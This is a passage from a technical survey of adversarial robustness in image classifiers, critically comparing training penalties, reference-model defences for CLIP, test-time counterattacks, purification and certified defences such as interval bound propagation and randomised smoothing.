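A penalty that actually flattens the loss also makes a network's robustness easier to test. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 network before and after a few epochs of adversarial training, at a budget of 4/255. Before adversarial training, it kept 38.0% accuracy under a one-step attack and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. Afterwards it kept 61.0% and 56.9%. The second network is much harder to fool, but its most damaging input changes are easier to find because a single gradient already points to nearly the worst one available.

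Penalties on slope, curvature and local linearity constrain the network's function near the data, and networks trained with them behave much like that second network. The Max-Mahalanobis loss controls how features are arranged at the training images, and the diversity penalty does the same for the probabilities of the incorrect classes, but neither directly limits how fast the outputs change nearby. The robustness of networks trained with either method depended almost entirely on the attacker's choice of loss or step size.

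Fidel, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, explicitly pursue both aims, with a separate penalty for each. The first limits the slopes of the network's outputs, to push the boundary away. The second compares each neuron's value on the clean image with its values on five randomly altered copies and penalises the differences. This is meant to bring the loss gradients close to zero, making adversarial examples harder to find. They report that the combination withstood a range of adaptive attacks under L2 budgets.

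But a network's output can be stable when its input is perturbed in five random directions and still fail in the direction an attacker would choose. If the second penalty only slows the search for adversarial examples, a white-box attacker can overcome it with more steps or a boundary attack. A fair test would train one network with each penalty alone and attack both networks until accuracy stops falling.

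## Experiments on defences that lean on a reference model

Most penalties compare a network's response to a clean image with its response to an altered one. Other defences use a second model that has already learned something useful, such as which classes look alike or what clean photographs look like. How much harder this makes an attack depends on which parts of the defence still run after training.

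| Role of the second model | Runs after training? | What a white-box attacker faces |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher whose outputs serve as labels | No | The finished network alone |
| Anchor that limits how far fine-tuning moves a model | No | The finished network alone |
| Guide for training a denoiser | The denoiser does | Denoiser and classifier as one chain |
| Cleaner or detector for each new image | Yes | Every step it takes, including any randomness |

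### Distillation and the temperature

Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner broke, uses a teacher. Its labels are the teacher's probabilities, softened by a temperature T that divides the logits before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The designers trained the student at a high temperature T too, then set T back to 1 for use. *LTD* (Chen and Lee, 2021) explains why this masks gradients. To give a confident answer after the division by T, the student has to produce logits T times larger, and these are no longer scaled down when T = 1.

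Suppose training at T = 40 leaves a gap of 5 between the correct class and the others after the logits are divided by T. The gap in the raw logits is then 200, which is large enough for the cross-entropy gradient to round to zero when T is set back to 1. The change of temperature causes this gradient masking, so a network trained at T = 40 on ordinary labels, without a teacher, would probably show it too.

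Chen and Lee's method, low-temperature distillation, softens only the teacher's outputs and keeps the student's temperature at T = 1 throughout. The teacher is an ordinary network trained on clean images. The student trains with TRADES, but the teacher's softened probabilities replace the correct labels in the cross-entropy term. The table gives results on CIFAR-10.

| Labels | Clean | AutoAttack |
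|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (TRADES) | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Teacher, T = 1 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Teacher, T = 5 | 86.2% | 55.1% |
| Teacher, T = 10 | 84.7% | 53.6% |
| Teacher, T = 12 | 77.5% | 43.9% |
| Teacher, T = 15 | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| Teacher, T = 20 | 94.4% | 0.0% |

At the best temperature, the teacher adds two points. But 1.3 of them already appear at T = 1, where a CIFAR-10 teacher is so confident that its outputs hardly differ from ordinary labels. The TRADES figure comes from the public leaderboard, so differences in training may explain part of the gain. When Chen and Lee combined their labels with a stronger training method, they gained 0.7 points over that method's published score.

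The collapse at T = 15 comes from a different kind of gradient masking. Accuracy against the training attack was almost 100%, but AutoAttack fooled the network on every image. If the teacher's top logit leads nine others by 15, a temperature of 15 gives the correct class a probability of only 0.23. Naseer and colleagues saw strong masking from label smoothing with a target of 0.25, though mainly under one-step training. Keeping the student's temperature fixed prevents the old fault, but labels that are too soft can still mask gradients.

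### A clean model as a guide

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, or LBGAT, match logits instead of probabilities. They train two networks together, a robust one (R) and a clean one (C), and minimise

‖z_R(x′) − z_C(x)‖² + CE( p_C(x), y )

The robust network is trained only on adversarial examples x′, without using labels directly, to reproduce the logits that the clean network gives to the unaltered image. The first term also trains the clean network, so the clean network's logits shift towards ones the robust network can match. The defender discards the clean network after training.

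Adversarial logit pairing uses a similar penalty, but its target is the defended network's own output on the clean image. Cui and colleagues argue that a network trained on clean images provides a better target, because adversarial training makes a network worse at capturing which classes are similar, for example that a dog is easier to mistake for a cat than for a truck.

The table shows the results on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 0.031. The last row adds the TRADES penalty to the LBGAT loss.

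| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 1 | 62.4% | 25.3% | 22.2% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 56.5% | 30.9% | 26.9% |
| LBGAT | 70.0% | 33.0% | 27.1% |
| LBGAT with TRADES, weight 6 | 60.4% | 35.5% | 29.3% |

LBGAT on its own gains 13.5 points on clean images and 0.2 under AutoAttack compared with TRADES at β = 6, so the guide mostly preserves clean accuracy. This is still an improvement, because TRADES can raise its clean accuracy only by giving up robustness, and at β = 1 it is less accurate than LBGAT both on clean images and under AutoAttack. LBGAT with the TRADES penalty gains 2.5 points of robustness on CIFAR-100 but only 0.5 on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy falls by 2.9 points.

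PGD overstated the method's advantage, as it did for several of the newer penalties. The last row led TRADES by 4.6 points under PGD, nearly twice its lead under AutoAttack.

Cui and colleagues also tried a fixed guide, trained beforehand. Under PGD attack on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 27.5% with ordinary adversarial training, 30.2% with the fixed guide and 34.3% with the learnable guide. They attribute the learnable guide's higher accuracy to its learnable boundary. But the fixed guide was a pair of large networks and the learnable one a small ResNet-18, so using a smaller or less confident guide might explain some of the difference.

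### Anchoring CLIP to its original

An anchor has a more modest purpose than a teacher. It is meant to stop adversarial training from destroying abilities the model already has. This matters for CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and their captions. CLIP turns each image or text into a list of numbers called an embedding. To classify a photograph, it picks the class whose description, such as "a photo of a dog", has the closest embedding to the photograph's. It can therefore sort images into classes it wasn't trained on, which is called zero-shot classification.

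TeCoA, the basic method for making CLIP robust, fine-tunes the image encoder on adversarial ImageNet images. Two later methods also use the original CLIP as a reference. PMG-AFT penalises divergence between the tuned model's class probabilities and those of the original. FARE, which uses no labels, alters each image to move its embedding away from the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image, then trains the encoder to reduce that distance.

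Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, compared these methods with their own, AdvFLYP. Instead of ImageNet, it uses a million captioned images from the web, and trains CLIP to match each altered image with its own caption rather than the other captions in the batch. Its feature penalty for each image is

‖f(x′) − F(x′)‖ + ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖

where f is the encoder in training, F is a frozen copy of the original, and both produce embeddings of length one. The first term is the anchor, which keeps the tuned encoder close to the original. The second keeps the altered image's embedding close to the clean one's. A logit penalty has the same two parts, with divergences between matching probabilities in place of distances.

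Together, the two penalties raised robust accuracy from 35.61% to 38.39%, averaged over 14 datasets and three attacks, at a perturbation budget of 1/255. The table shows results for the two penalties separately, under AutoAttack only.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 0.05% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 33.9% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 34.9% |
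| AdvFLYP, logit penalty | 53.9% | 37.4% |
| AdvFLYP, feature penalty | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| AdvFLYP, both | 55.8% | 37.7% |

The feature penalty recovers 3.2 points of clean accuracy and adds almost no robustness. The logit penalty adds 2.5 points of robustness but recovers little clean accuracy. These gains may not both come from the original CLIP, because each penalty also contains a part that doesn't involve the frozen copy. In the logit penalty, that part compares the tuned model's outputs on the clean and altered images, much as TRADES does, and could easily account for the robustness gain by itself.

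There is also reason to doubt that the anchor adds robustness here, because Xing and colleagues feed the altered image to the frozen copy. When tuning begins, the tuned encoder f and the frozen copy F are identical, so an image altered to fool one also fools the other, and the anchor pulls f towards a distorted embedding. Using F(x), the frozen copy's embedding of the clean image, as the target would avoid this problem.

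PMG-AFT and TeCoA can be compared more fairly, since both used ImageNet. PMG-AFT, the anchored method, was 2.9 points better on clean images and 1.7 points better under AutoAttack. Its anchor still didn't keep CLIP from specialising. Clean accuracy rose from the original model's 59.8% to 61.7% on ImageNet, but fell from 33.3% to 21.5% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions.

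These gains all depend on a very small budget. At 4/255, AdvFLYP kept 4.2% accuracy under AutoAttack without the penalties and 4.0% with them.

TGA-ZSR, an anchored method, encourages the tuned model to attend to the same regions of an image as the original CLIP. It kept 37.9% accuracy under ten steps of PGD and 38.2% under a Carlini–Wagner attack, the best results among the earlier methods. But its accuracy fell to 0.07% under AutoAttack, about the same as for CLIP with no defence.

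### A denoiser guided by a classifier's features

A denoiser trained to make images look clean can leave small errors that grow as they pass through the classifier. To address this, the high-level representation guided denoiser, from the 2018 computer-vision conference CVPR, is trained to bring the classifier's late-layer features on the denoised image closer to those on the clean one.

The denoiser is a neural network with usable gradients and no randomness, so an attacker can treat it as extra layers at the front of the classifier. Athalye and Carlini (2018) did this with unmodified PGD in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0% at a budget of 4/255, which is smaller than the denoiser's designers had considered, and every attempt to produce a chosen wrong class succeeded.

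The designers called their tests white-box, but their attacker knew only the classifier and did not know about the denoiser in front of it. Carlini and Wagner had introduced this kind of unaware attacker in their audit of ten detectors. Athalye and Carlini explain that it was meant to show that some defences fail even against an extremely weak opponent. Passing such a test is little evidence of robustness, since even a black-box attacker may know that a defence exists. The guide's features shaped how the denoiser treated the adversarial examples in its training set, but they did not limit what a new attack could do to the two networks together.

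### Counterattacks at test time

The same question about the attacker's knowledge arises for defences that use CLIP itself to repair images. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, noticed that the embeddings of adversarial images move unusually little when someone adds slight random noise. They took this as a sign that the attack had pushed the image into a region where its wrong embedding is stable. Their defence tries to push it out again:

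1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 and measure how far the embedding moves, as a share of its length.
2. If it moves by 20% or more, treat the image as clean and classify the noisy version.
3. Otherwise, take two PGD steps that move the embedding as far as possible from where it started.
4. Average the noise and the two later perturbations, giving the later ones more weight, and classify the result.

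The method needs no training and no label. Across 16 datasets, average accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 1/255 rose from 2.7% to 39.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.8%.

However, the attacker in these tests knew CLIP's weights and gradients but not the counterattack, as Xing and colleagues acknowledge. Their appendix sketches an adaptive attack that approximates the counterattack by a single step and follows the gradient through it, but they give no results for it. The 39.2% is therefore accuracy against an attacker unaware of the counterattack, which is the same weak test that the CVPR denoiser passed.

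An attacker who knows about the defence might not need to beat the counterattack. If the altered image is sensitive enough to noise, the defence stops at the second step and adds only random noise, which alone left 3.9% accuracy in the same tests. The attacker could aim for this early stop by adding the noise measurement to the objective as a penalty, as with any other detector.

Later tests suggest that the defence can fail even when the attack isn't adapted to it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, attacked it with a budget of 4/255 on a different version of CLIP. On general object datasets it kept 14.7% accuracy under PGD and 0.6% under an attack they call AutoAttack, which was only the targeted version of Auto-PGD with 50 steps. At the original budget, on the version of CLIP that Xing and colleagues had used, they measured 30.9% accuracy instead of 39.2%.

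The counterattack helped much less when CLIP was already robust. It added 2.5 points to a model tuned with TeCoA, 2.1 with PMG-AFT and 13.9 with FARE, the least robust of the three. Xing and colleagues think that adversarial tuning makes the encoder less expressive, which limits what the counterattack can do. Another explanation is that, on a fragile model, an attack that doesn't account for the counterattack stops at the first error it finds, often so close to the undefended model's decision boundary that a modest push can reverse it. A robust model would have fewer such errors.

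### A backdoor as a detector

Wang and colleagues propose a better way to decide which images need repair. Attackers normally use backdoors, which change a model so that a hidden trigger produces a chosen output. Here the defender installs one, and its trigger is the typical effect of an adversarial example.

They run 1,000 ImageNet photographs through one layer of CLIP, both clean and altered by PGD, and average the shift in the layer's activations. From this shift they keep the part that lies in directions clean images rarely use, and call it t. They then choose an output direction y, based on an arbitrary phrase such as "a white teapot", and change the layer's weights W to

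W′ = W + y·tᵀ / ‖t‖²

With the settings used, each unit of activation along t now adds 8 units of output along y, while activation at right angles to t adds none. The defence measures the output along y, called the probe response, and flags any image whose response is above 1.93, a threshold that 5% of clean calibration images exceed. For each flagged image, it takes two steps that push the embedding away from its current position, much like the earlier counterattack, and one step towards the activations typical of clean images.

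Across 16 datasets, accuracy under PGD at 1/255 rose from 1.0% to 52.3%. Most of this gain depends on the two steps that push the embedding away, since accuracy was only 22.3% without them. The probe helps by choosing the right images. Xing and colleagues could also raise their robust accuracy from 39.2% to 44.5% by counterattacking more images, but clean accuracy then dropped from 59.8% to 47.8%.

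Wang and colleagues did test an attacker who knew about the probe. The attack maximised

CE( f(x′), y ) − β · max( 0, p(x′) − 1.93 )

where p is the probe response and y is now the correct label. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet under ten steps at 1/255.

| | β = 0 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| With the defence | 39.6% | 34.0% | 27.2% | 34.7% |

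The rise from 27.2% to 34.7% comes from a weaker attack rather than a stronger defence. The attacker sets β, while the weights, the threshold, the repair steps and the set of images the attacker may use are the same in every column. With β at 1, the search puts more weight on lowering the probe response and less on causing an error. The first row confirms this, because even with the defence switched off, the attack now fails on 2.6% of images, although the plain attack fooled CLIP on all of them. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation.

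The defence's robust accuracy on these images is therefore at most 27.2%. Taking the worst result for each image across the four values of β would probably give a lower figure, as would trying values between 0.1 and 1, where the attack's best setting may well be.

The attack also does not account for the repair steps. If both rows describe the same altered images, the attack at β = 0.1 had already made the undefended model misclassify 99.7% of them. Nearly all of the 27.2% must then be images that the probe still flagged and the repair steps fixed. A stronger attack could alternate between causing misclassification and lowering the probe response, as Bryniarski and colleagues do, or include the three repair steps in its gradient. Ten steps is also few for an attack with two goals.

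### Purification with a generative model

Purification alters the input using a model of what clean images look like instead of a counterattack. In diffusion-based purification, the defender adds enough random noise to mask a small adversarial change, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps. Score-based purification, a closely related method, uses a generative model to estimate the score, the direction in which an image becomes more probable, and repeatedly moves the image in that direction. Both methods can protect a classifier that someone else trained.

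An attacker has to deal with both the random noise and a long chain of cleaning steps. One version of BPDA avoids the chain by skipping the cleaner on the backward pass, but Croce and colleagues warn that this attack gets weaker as the number of steps grows. Testers who rely on it may therefore overestimate a purifier's robustness.

Their audit of test-time methods included one noise-removing defence, a score-based purifier. They attacked it using Auto-PGD, averaging over the noise and without BPDA. The classifier behind it was not robust, so the remaining 33.7% accuracy came entirely from the purifier. This result doesn't show how newer diffusion models would do. A better image model might remove adversarial changes more completely, but a longer purification chain makes the test less reliable.

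### Reference or adversarial training?

When a second model purifies images for an undefended classifier, its contribution is easy to see. Teachers and anchors are harder to judge because they are always used alongside adversarial training. An anchor to the original CLIP can't create robustness alone, because the original CLIP satisfies it perfectly and has an accuracy of 0.05% under AutoAttack. Training a student to copy a clean teacher only on clean images likewise wouldn't train it to resist attacks. The robustness comes from training on adversarial examples, and it is still unclear how much the reference model adds.

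If removing the reference model leaves the network without a target, a fairer control is to supply one that needs no second model. For LBGAT, this is the network's own output on clean inputs, as in logit pairing. Cui and colleagues found 28.9% accuracy for logit pairing on CIFAR-100 and 34.3% for LBGAT, which favours using a separate guide model. But they ran this comparison only under PGD, and logit pairing also trains on the labels directly. That may put it at a disadvantage, because adding such training to LBGAT lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57.6% to 55.5%.

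Another of their experiments is more informative because it used AutoAttack. They made the robust and clean networks share all their weights except those in the layers that normalise activations. Accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 fell from 27.1% to 24.0%, or from 29.3% to 27.3% with the TRADES penalty. Giving the clean network its own weights therefore seems to help, although sharing also leaves the robust network less freedom to fit adversarial images.

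The control for low-temperature distillation is label smoothing with the same average softness as the teacher's labels. If label smoothing did equally well, the teacher's knowledge of similar classes would be irrelevant. Each AdvFLYP penalty has two halves that need separate runs, one with only the frozen CLIP and one with only the tuned model's own output on clean inputs.

*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) includes a control that replaces the reference model. The defence runs each image through an adversarially trained network twice. The first pass averages over noisy copies to guess the class, and the second keeps only the neurons that matter most for that class. In one version, the reference model, CLIP, ranks the neurons in advance by comparing their activations with class names. The control instead ranks them by switching off one neuron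 at a time and measuring how much the class's logit falls.

The version without CLIP ranked the neurons slightly better, but it took 28 minutes for 512 neurons instead of 2 minutes. CLIP therefore saves time here and isn't the source of the robustness. Under the designers' own adaptive attacks, the defence gained 1.5 points on average over earlier test-time methods. Most of the robustness came from the underlying adversarially trained network.

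## Mathematical guarantees and their limits

Measured accuracy under attack can always fall if someone finds a better attack. A certificate proves that, for one image, no change within a given budget and norm alters the network's prediction. The proof covers attacks nobody has invented yet, and it holds however much the attacker knows about the defence.

The proof shows only that an answer is stable. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a network can be confidently wrong about an image and still have a certificate for the wrong answer. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that are both classified correctly and certified at the stated budget. This is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

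Finding the exact worst case for a network of ReLU neurons is NP-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Most practical methods instead compute a more pessimistic bound, which takes less time.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP), which needs the least computation of these methods, replaces each number in the network with a range and passes the ranges forward layer by layer. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it uses the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. It does the reverse to find the highest value. A ReLU then sets any negative end of a range to zero.

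Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, 0.6 and 0.4, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. Two ReLU neurons, h₁ and h₂, feed the margin between the correct class and the only wrong one:

| Quantity | Clean image | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Margin = h₁ − h₂ + 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

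IBP's lower bound on the margin is negative, so IBP can't certify this image. But no attack within the budget would succeed. Both neurons stay above zero throughout the budget, so the margin is x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.6, which never drops below 0.1. IBP's bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.5, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.7, and no single image can have both values.

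At a budget of 0.05, the IBP bound is 0.15, so IBP certifies the image. For a budget of ε in this example, the bound is 0.4 − 5ε and the true worst case is 0.4 − 3ε. IBP can therefore certify the image only for budgets below 0.08, although the image is safe up to about 0.13. In a deep network, the gap between the bound and the true worst case builds up from layer to layer.

Training can make the bound tighter. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes losses that mix the adversarial loss with one computed from the IBP bound. One of them is

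(1 − α) · L(PGD image) + α · L(IBP bound)

The true worst-case loss lies between the PGD estimate and the IBP bound. In the example, the cross-entropy is 0.64 at the true worst case and 0.74 at the IBP bound. The second term works as a regulariser that favours networks whose ranges stay narrow. De Palma gave it a weight of 0.004 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, but 0.5 at 8/255. Bounds tighter than IBP tend to work less well in training because they are less smooth.

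The defender discards this term after training, like any other regulariser. A tester can then compute bounds on the finished network, often with a slower but more exact method, and get a proof of robustness rather than only the evidence of a failed attack.

### Lipschitz bounds

A network's Lipschitz constant, L, is the most its outputs can change per unit of change in the input. If a tester knows L for the 2-norm (the L2 distance), a single run of the network gives a certificate. The answer can't change within a distance of

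radius = m / (L·√2)

where m is the gap between the two highest logits.

An image can be safer in a network that classifies it with a smaller margin. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 is enough to eliminate it. A network with Lipschitz constant L = 1 has a certified radius of 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34, 30 times smaller than the ordinary network's.

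For a network built from layers, multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on L. One way to keep it small is to add a penalty for each layer's weight matrix W:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here I is the identity matrix and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The penalty is zero when the layer preserves all distances, which means the layer has a constant of 1. Training also minimises the classification loss, which usually keeps the penalty slightly above zero. If each of 20 layers had a constant of 1.05, the bound on L would be 2.65, and the certified radius would shrink to 38% of its value at L = 1. The guarantee must therefore use the trained network's constant, not the target value of 1.

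Newer designs build the limit into the layers, so it holds exactly throughout training. They also need a loss that rewards large margins, since a network with L = 1 and tiny margins gets tiny certificates. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at a 2-norm radius of 1. Attention layers in transformers are harder to handle because they have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

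### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, including one whose inner workings are unknown. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If the top class wins a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up a share p_B, the certified radius in the 2-norm is

radius = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

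Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula follows from a Lipschitz bound. Moving the image a distance d moves the cloud of noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. On the bell-curve scale, the top class's probability can fall by at most d/σ and the runner-up's can rise by at most the same amount, so the two can't meet until 2d/σ equals the original gap between them.

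More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes the vote less decisive. If doubling σ to 1 changed the shares to 0.7 and 0.3, the radius would fall to 0.52. No single noise level does well at both small and large radii, so *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the level from image to image.

The defender can only estimate the shares, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* uses 10,000 noisy copies per certificate and allows a 0.1% chance of error. With those settings, the radius can't exceed about 3.2σ even if every copy gets the same answer.

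A reference model can help here without weakening the proof. In denoised smoothing, a diffusion model cleans each noisy copy of the input before classification. This resembles purification defences, which are difficult to test, but the guarantee depends only on the votes, so it holds even if the diffusion model works badly. A poor denoiser does lower certified accuracy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that the denoiser's errors do the most harm at large radii. Training the classifier to handle these errors raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 89.8% to 92.0% at a radius of 1.25.

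Smoothing also scales to large photographs. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) combines smoothing with other methods and reports certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5.

### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

The table compares certified and attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the max-norm. De Palma trained the first four networks, all with the same seven-layer architecture. SortNet is a Lipschitz-bounded design. The last row shows the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench.

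| Network | Budget | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training | 2/255 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| Adversarial training | 2/255 | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| Certified training | 8/255 | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |
| Adversarial training | 8/255 | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| SortNet | 8/255 | 54.8% | – | 40.4% |
| RobustBench leader | 8/255 | 93.7% | 74.1% | – |

At 8/255, the best certified accuracy is about 34 points below the best accuracy under attack, partly because verifiers can't certify networks trained only against attacks. De Palma's verifier had up to ten minutes per image and certified none of 500 images for the adversarially trained network at 8/255. That network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 41.6%, though the long record of attacks on adversarial training suggests it is near the top.

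A better verifier could add at most 1.3 points to the proven accuracy of the network that had certified training at 8/255, because its robust accuracy must lie between 35.1% and 36.4%. The network gets 55% of clean images right, compared with 78% for the adversarially trained one, because keeping the ranges narrow leaves it less freedom to fit the images.

The leader also used far more computation and 300 million generated training images. Generated images also help certified networks, by up to 8% in the work that Brau and colleagues review.

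Certificates are still worth having at these lower accuracies because a correct certified figure can't fall. The audits repeatedly cut published figures by tens of points, and a new attack could do the same to a leaderboard score. A certified figure also settles whether a new training method has improved robustness or merely masked gradients.

De Palma, for example, used the adversarially trained network in the second row of the table as a reference model and trained the first network to match its features. Adding the reference model to the same certified training raised clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, averaged over six runs. The certified gain is small, but gradient masking can't explain it. At 8/255, the reference model improved clean accuracy by about a percentage point and left certified accuracy almost unchanged.

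These guarantees depend on the certifying program being correct. Brau and colleagues describe a faulty certifier that certified a network as robust on 98.42% of MNIST images at a 2-norm radius of 1.58, although attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than this figure allows. A common way of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the constant and makes the certified radius too large. If the estimate is 1.0 and the true constant is 1.2, the certifier overstates every radius by 20%.

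Testers should therefore attack certified networks too. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that accuracy under AutoAttack can never be lower than certified accuracy. If the measured accuracy is lower, either the certifier or the attack code has a bug.

### Changes outside the certified norm

A guarantee in one norm may offer little protection in another. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who changes all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255 moves it a 2-norm distance of 1.74. The smoothing certificate of 0.64 therefore covers max-norm changes only up to about 2.9/255. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, the largest possible radius is about 1.6, so no image could get a certificate that covers the usual max-norm budget of 8/255.

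An attacker may also ignore the norm. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) designed the Shadow Attack to produce a wrong answer together with a certificate for it. The attack sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. Its objective rewards confidence in the wrong class and penalises large overall shifts in colour, abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and unequal changes to red, green and blue. The resulting perturbation is a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas, like a faint shadow, and can be very large in the 2-norm. The example pictures look natural, though Ghiasi and colleagues didn't report asking people to judge them.

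The attack on randomised smoothing averages its loss over 400 noisy copies of the image, so that the classifier assigns nearly all of them to the same wrong class. The table gives the average certified radius for clean and attacked images.

| σ | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
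| 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the false certificates were stronger than the genuine ones. Ghiasi and colleagues make this claim about their results in general, but their ImageNet figures show that the false certificates were weaker than the genuine ones at the two higher noise levels. They tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have found stronger false certificates.

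They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with a relative of IBP. At 8/255, the larger networks gave certified wrong answers on about 33% of attacked images and certified right answers on about 29% of clean ones.

These certificates are all mathematically correct. Each proves that small changes to the altered image won't change its label, and the original photograph lies outside the region that the proof covers. The Shadow Attack is therefore consistent with the guarantee about small changes, but it shows that a certificate doesn't prove an image is genuine.

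### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and that calling it a "guarantee" may lead users to drop other precautions. A certificate gives a distance within which changes to the input cannot change the classifier's answer, but in a deployed system nobody knows whether that answer is right. For example, a useless classifier that gives every image the same label would be certified on every input.

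Certified accuracy avoids this problem in testing, where the labels are known. In use, a certificate can still show that the network's answer is unchanged even if an attacker altered the image. If attackers can't move an image further than ε, and the image that arrives has a certified radius of at least ε, then the original image must lie inside the certified region, so the network would have given it the same answer.

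The dispute therefore depends on whether real attackers stay within the budget. There is little reason to think they would when a system accepts any photograph a stranger uploads, and for such systems Cullen and colleagues' warning is well founded. They acknowledge the argument that partial protection is better than none, but reply that users may mistake it for full protection.

They also warn that certificates can help an attacker by showing which regions contain no adversarial examples, and recommend sharing them only with trusted users. This could slow down an outsider, but a white-box attacker can compute the certificates anyway, so keeping them secret does not strengthen the guarantee.

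IBP-style methods need a lot of memory for large networks. Smoothing needs thousands of runs per image, but the defender can spread them over many processors. Cullen and colleagues complain that researchers rarely compare these computing requirements across methods, which makes it hard to choose between them.

### Detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

Mathematical results can also cast doubt on a defence that has no certificate. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that, given unlimited computing time, the perturbation budget that detection can withstand is at most twice the budget that classification can. Detection looks easier than this because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong with an input.

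Take a detector that is robust at budget ε. It classifies the clean image correctly, and it either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If it accepts the image, return its answer.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 for an image that it accepts, and return its answer for that one.

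Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image by at most ε/2. Any image within ε/2 of the altered image is within ε of the clean one, where every answer the detector accepts is correct. The search always finds an image that the detector accepts, because the clean image is itself within ε/2 of the altered one and the detector accepts it.

The search makes this classifier impractical. For a CIFAR-10 detector with a perturbation limit of 8/255, there can be about 10^2,930 images within half that distance of the input. A gradient-based search would be faster, but it might miss the images that the detector accepts.

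The construction also works in reverse. One can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector for ε by rejecting any image that has a differently classified neighbour within ε/2. This detector also rejects clean images near the decision boundary, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

Tramèr uses the result to check whether a detector's claimed performance is plausible. The claims for one CIFAR-10 detector implied at least 75% robust accuracy at a 2-norm budget of 2.9. If they were true, there would also be a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier much more robust than the best of the time, although none of the detectors' designers had claimed such an advance. For one MNIST detector, the budget was larger than the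 average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could replace one digit with another.

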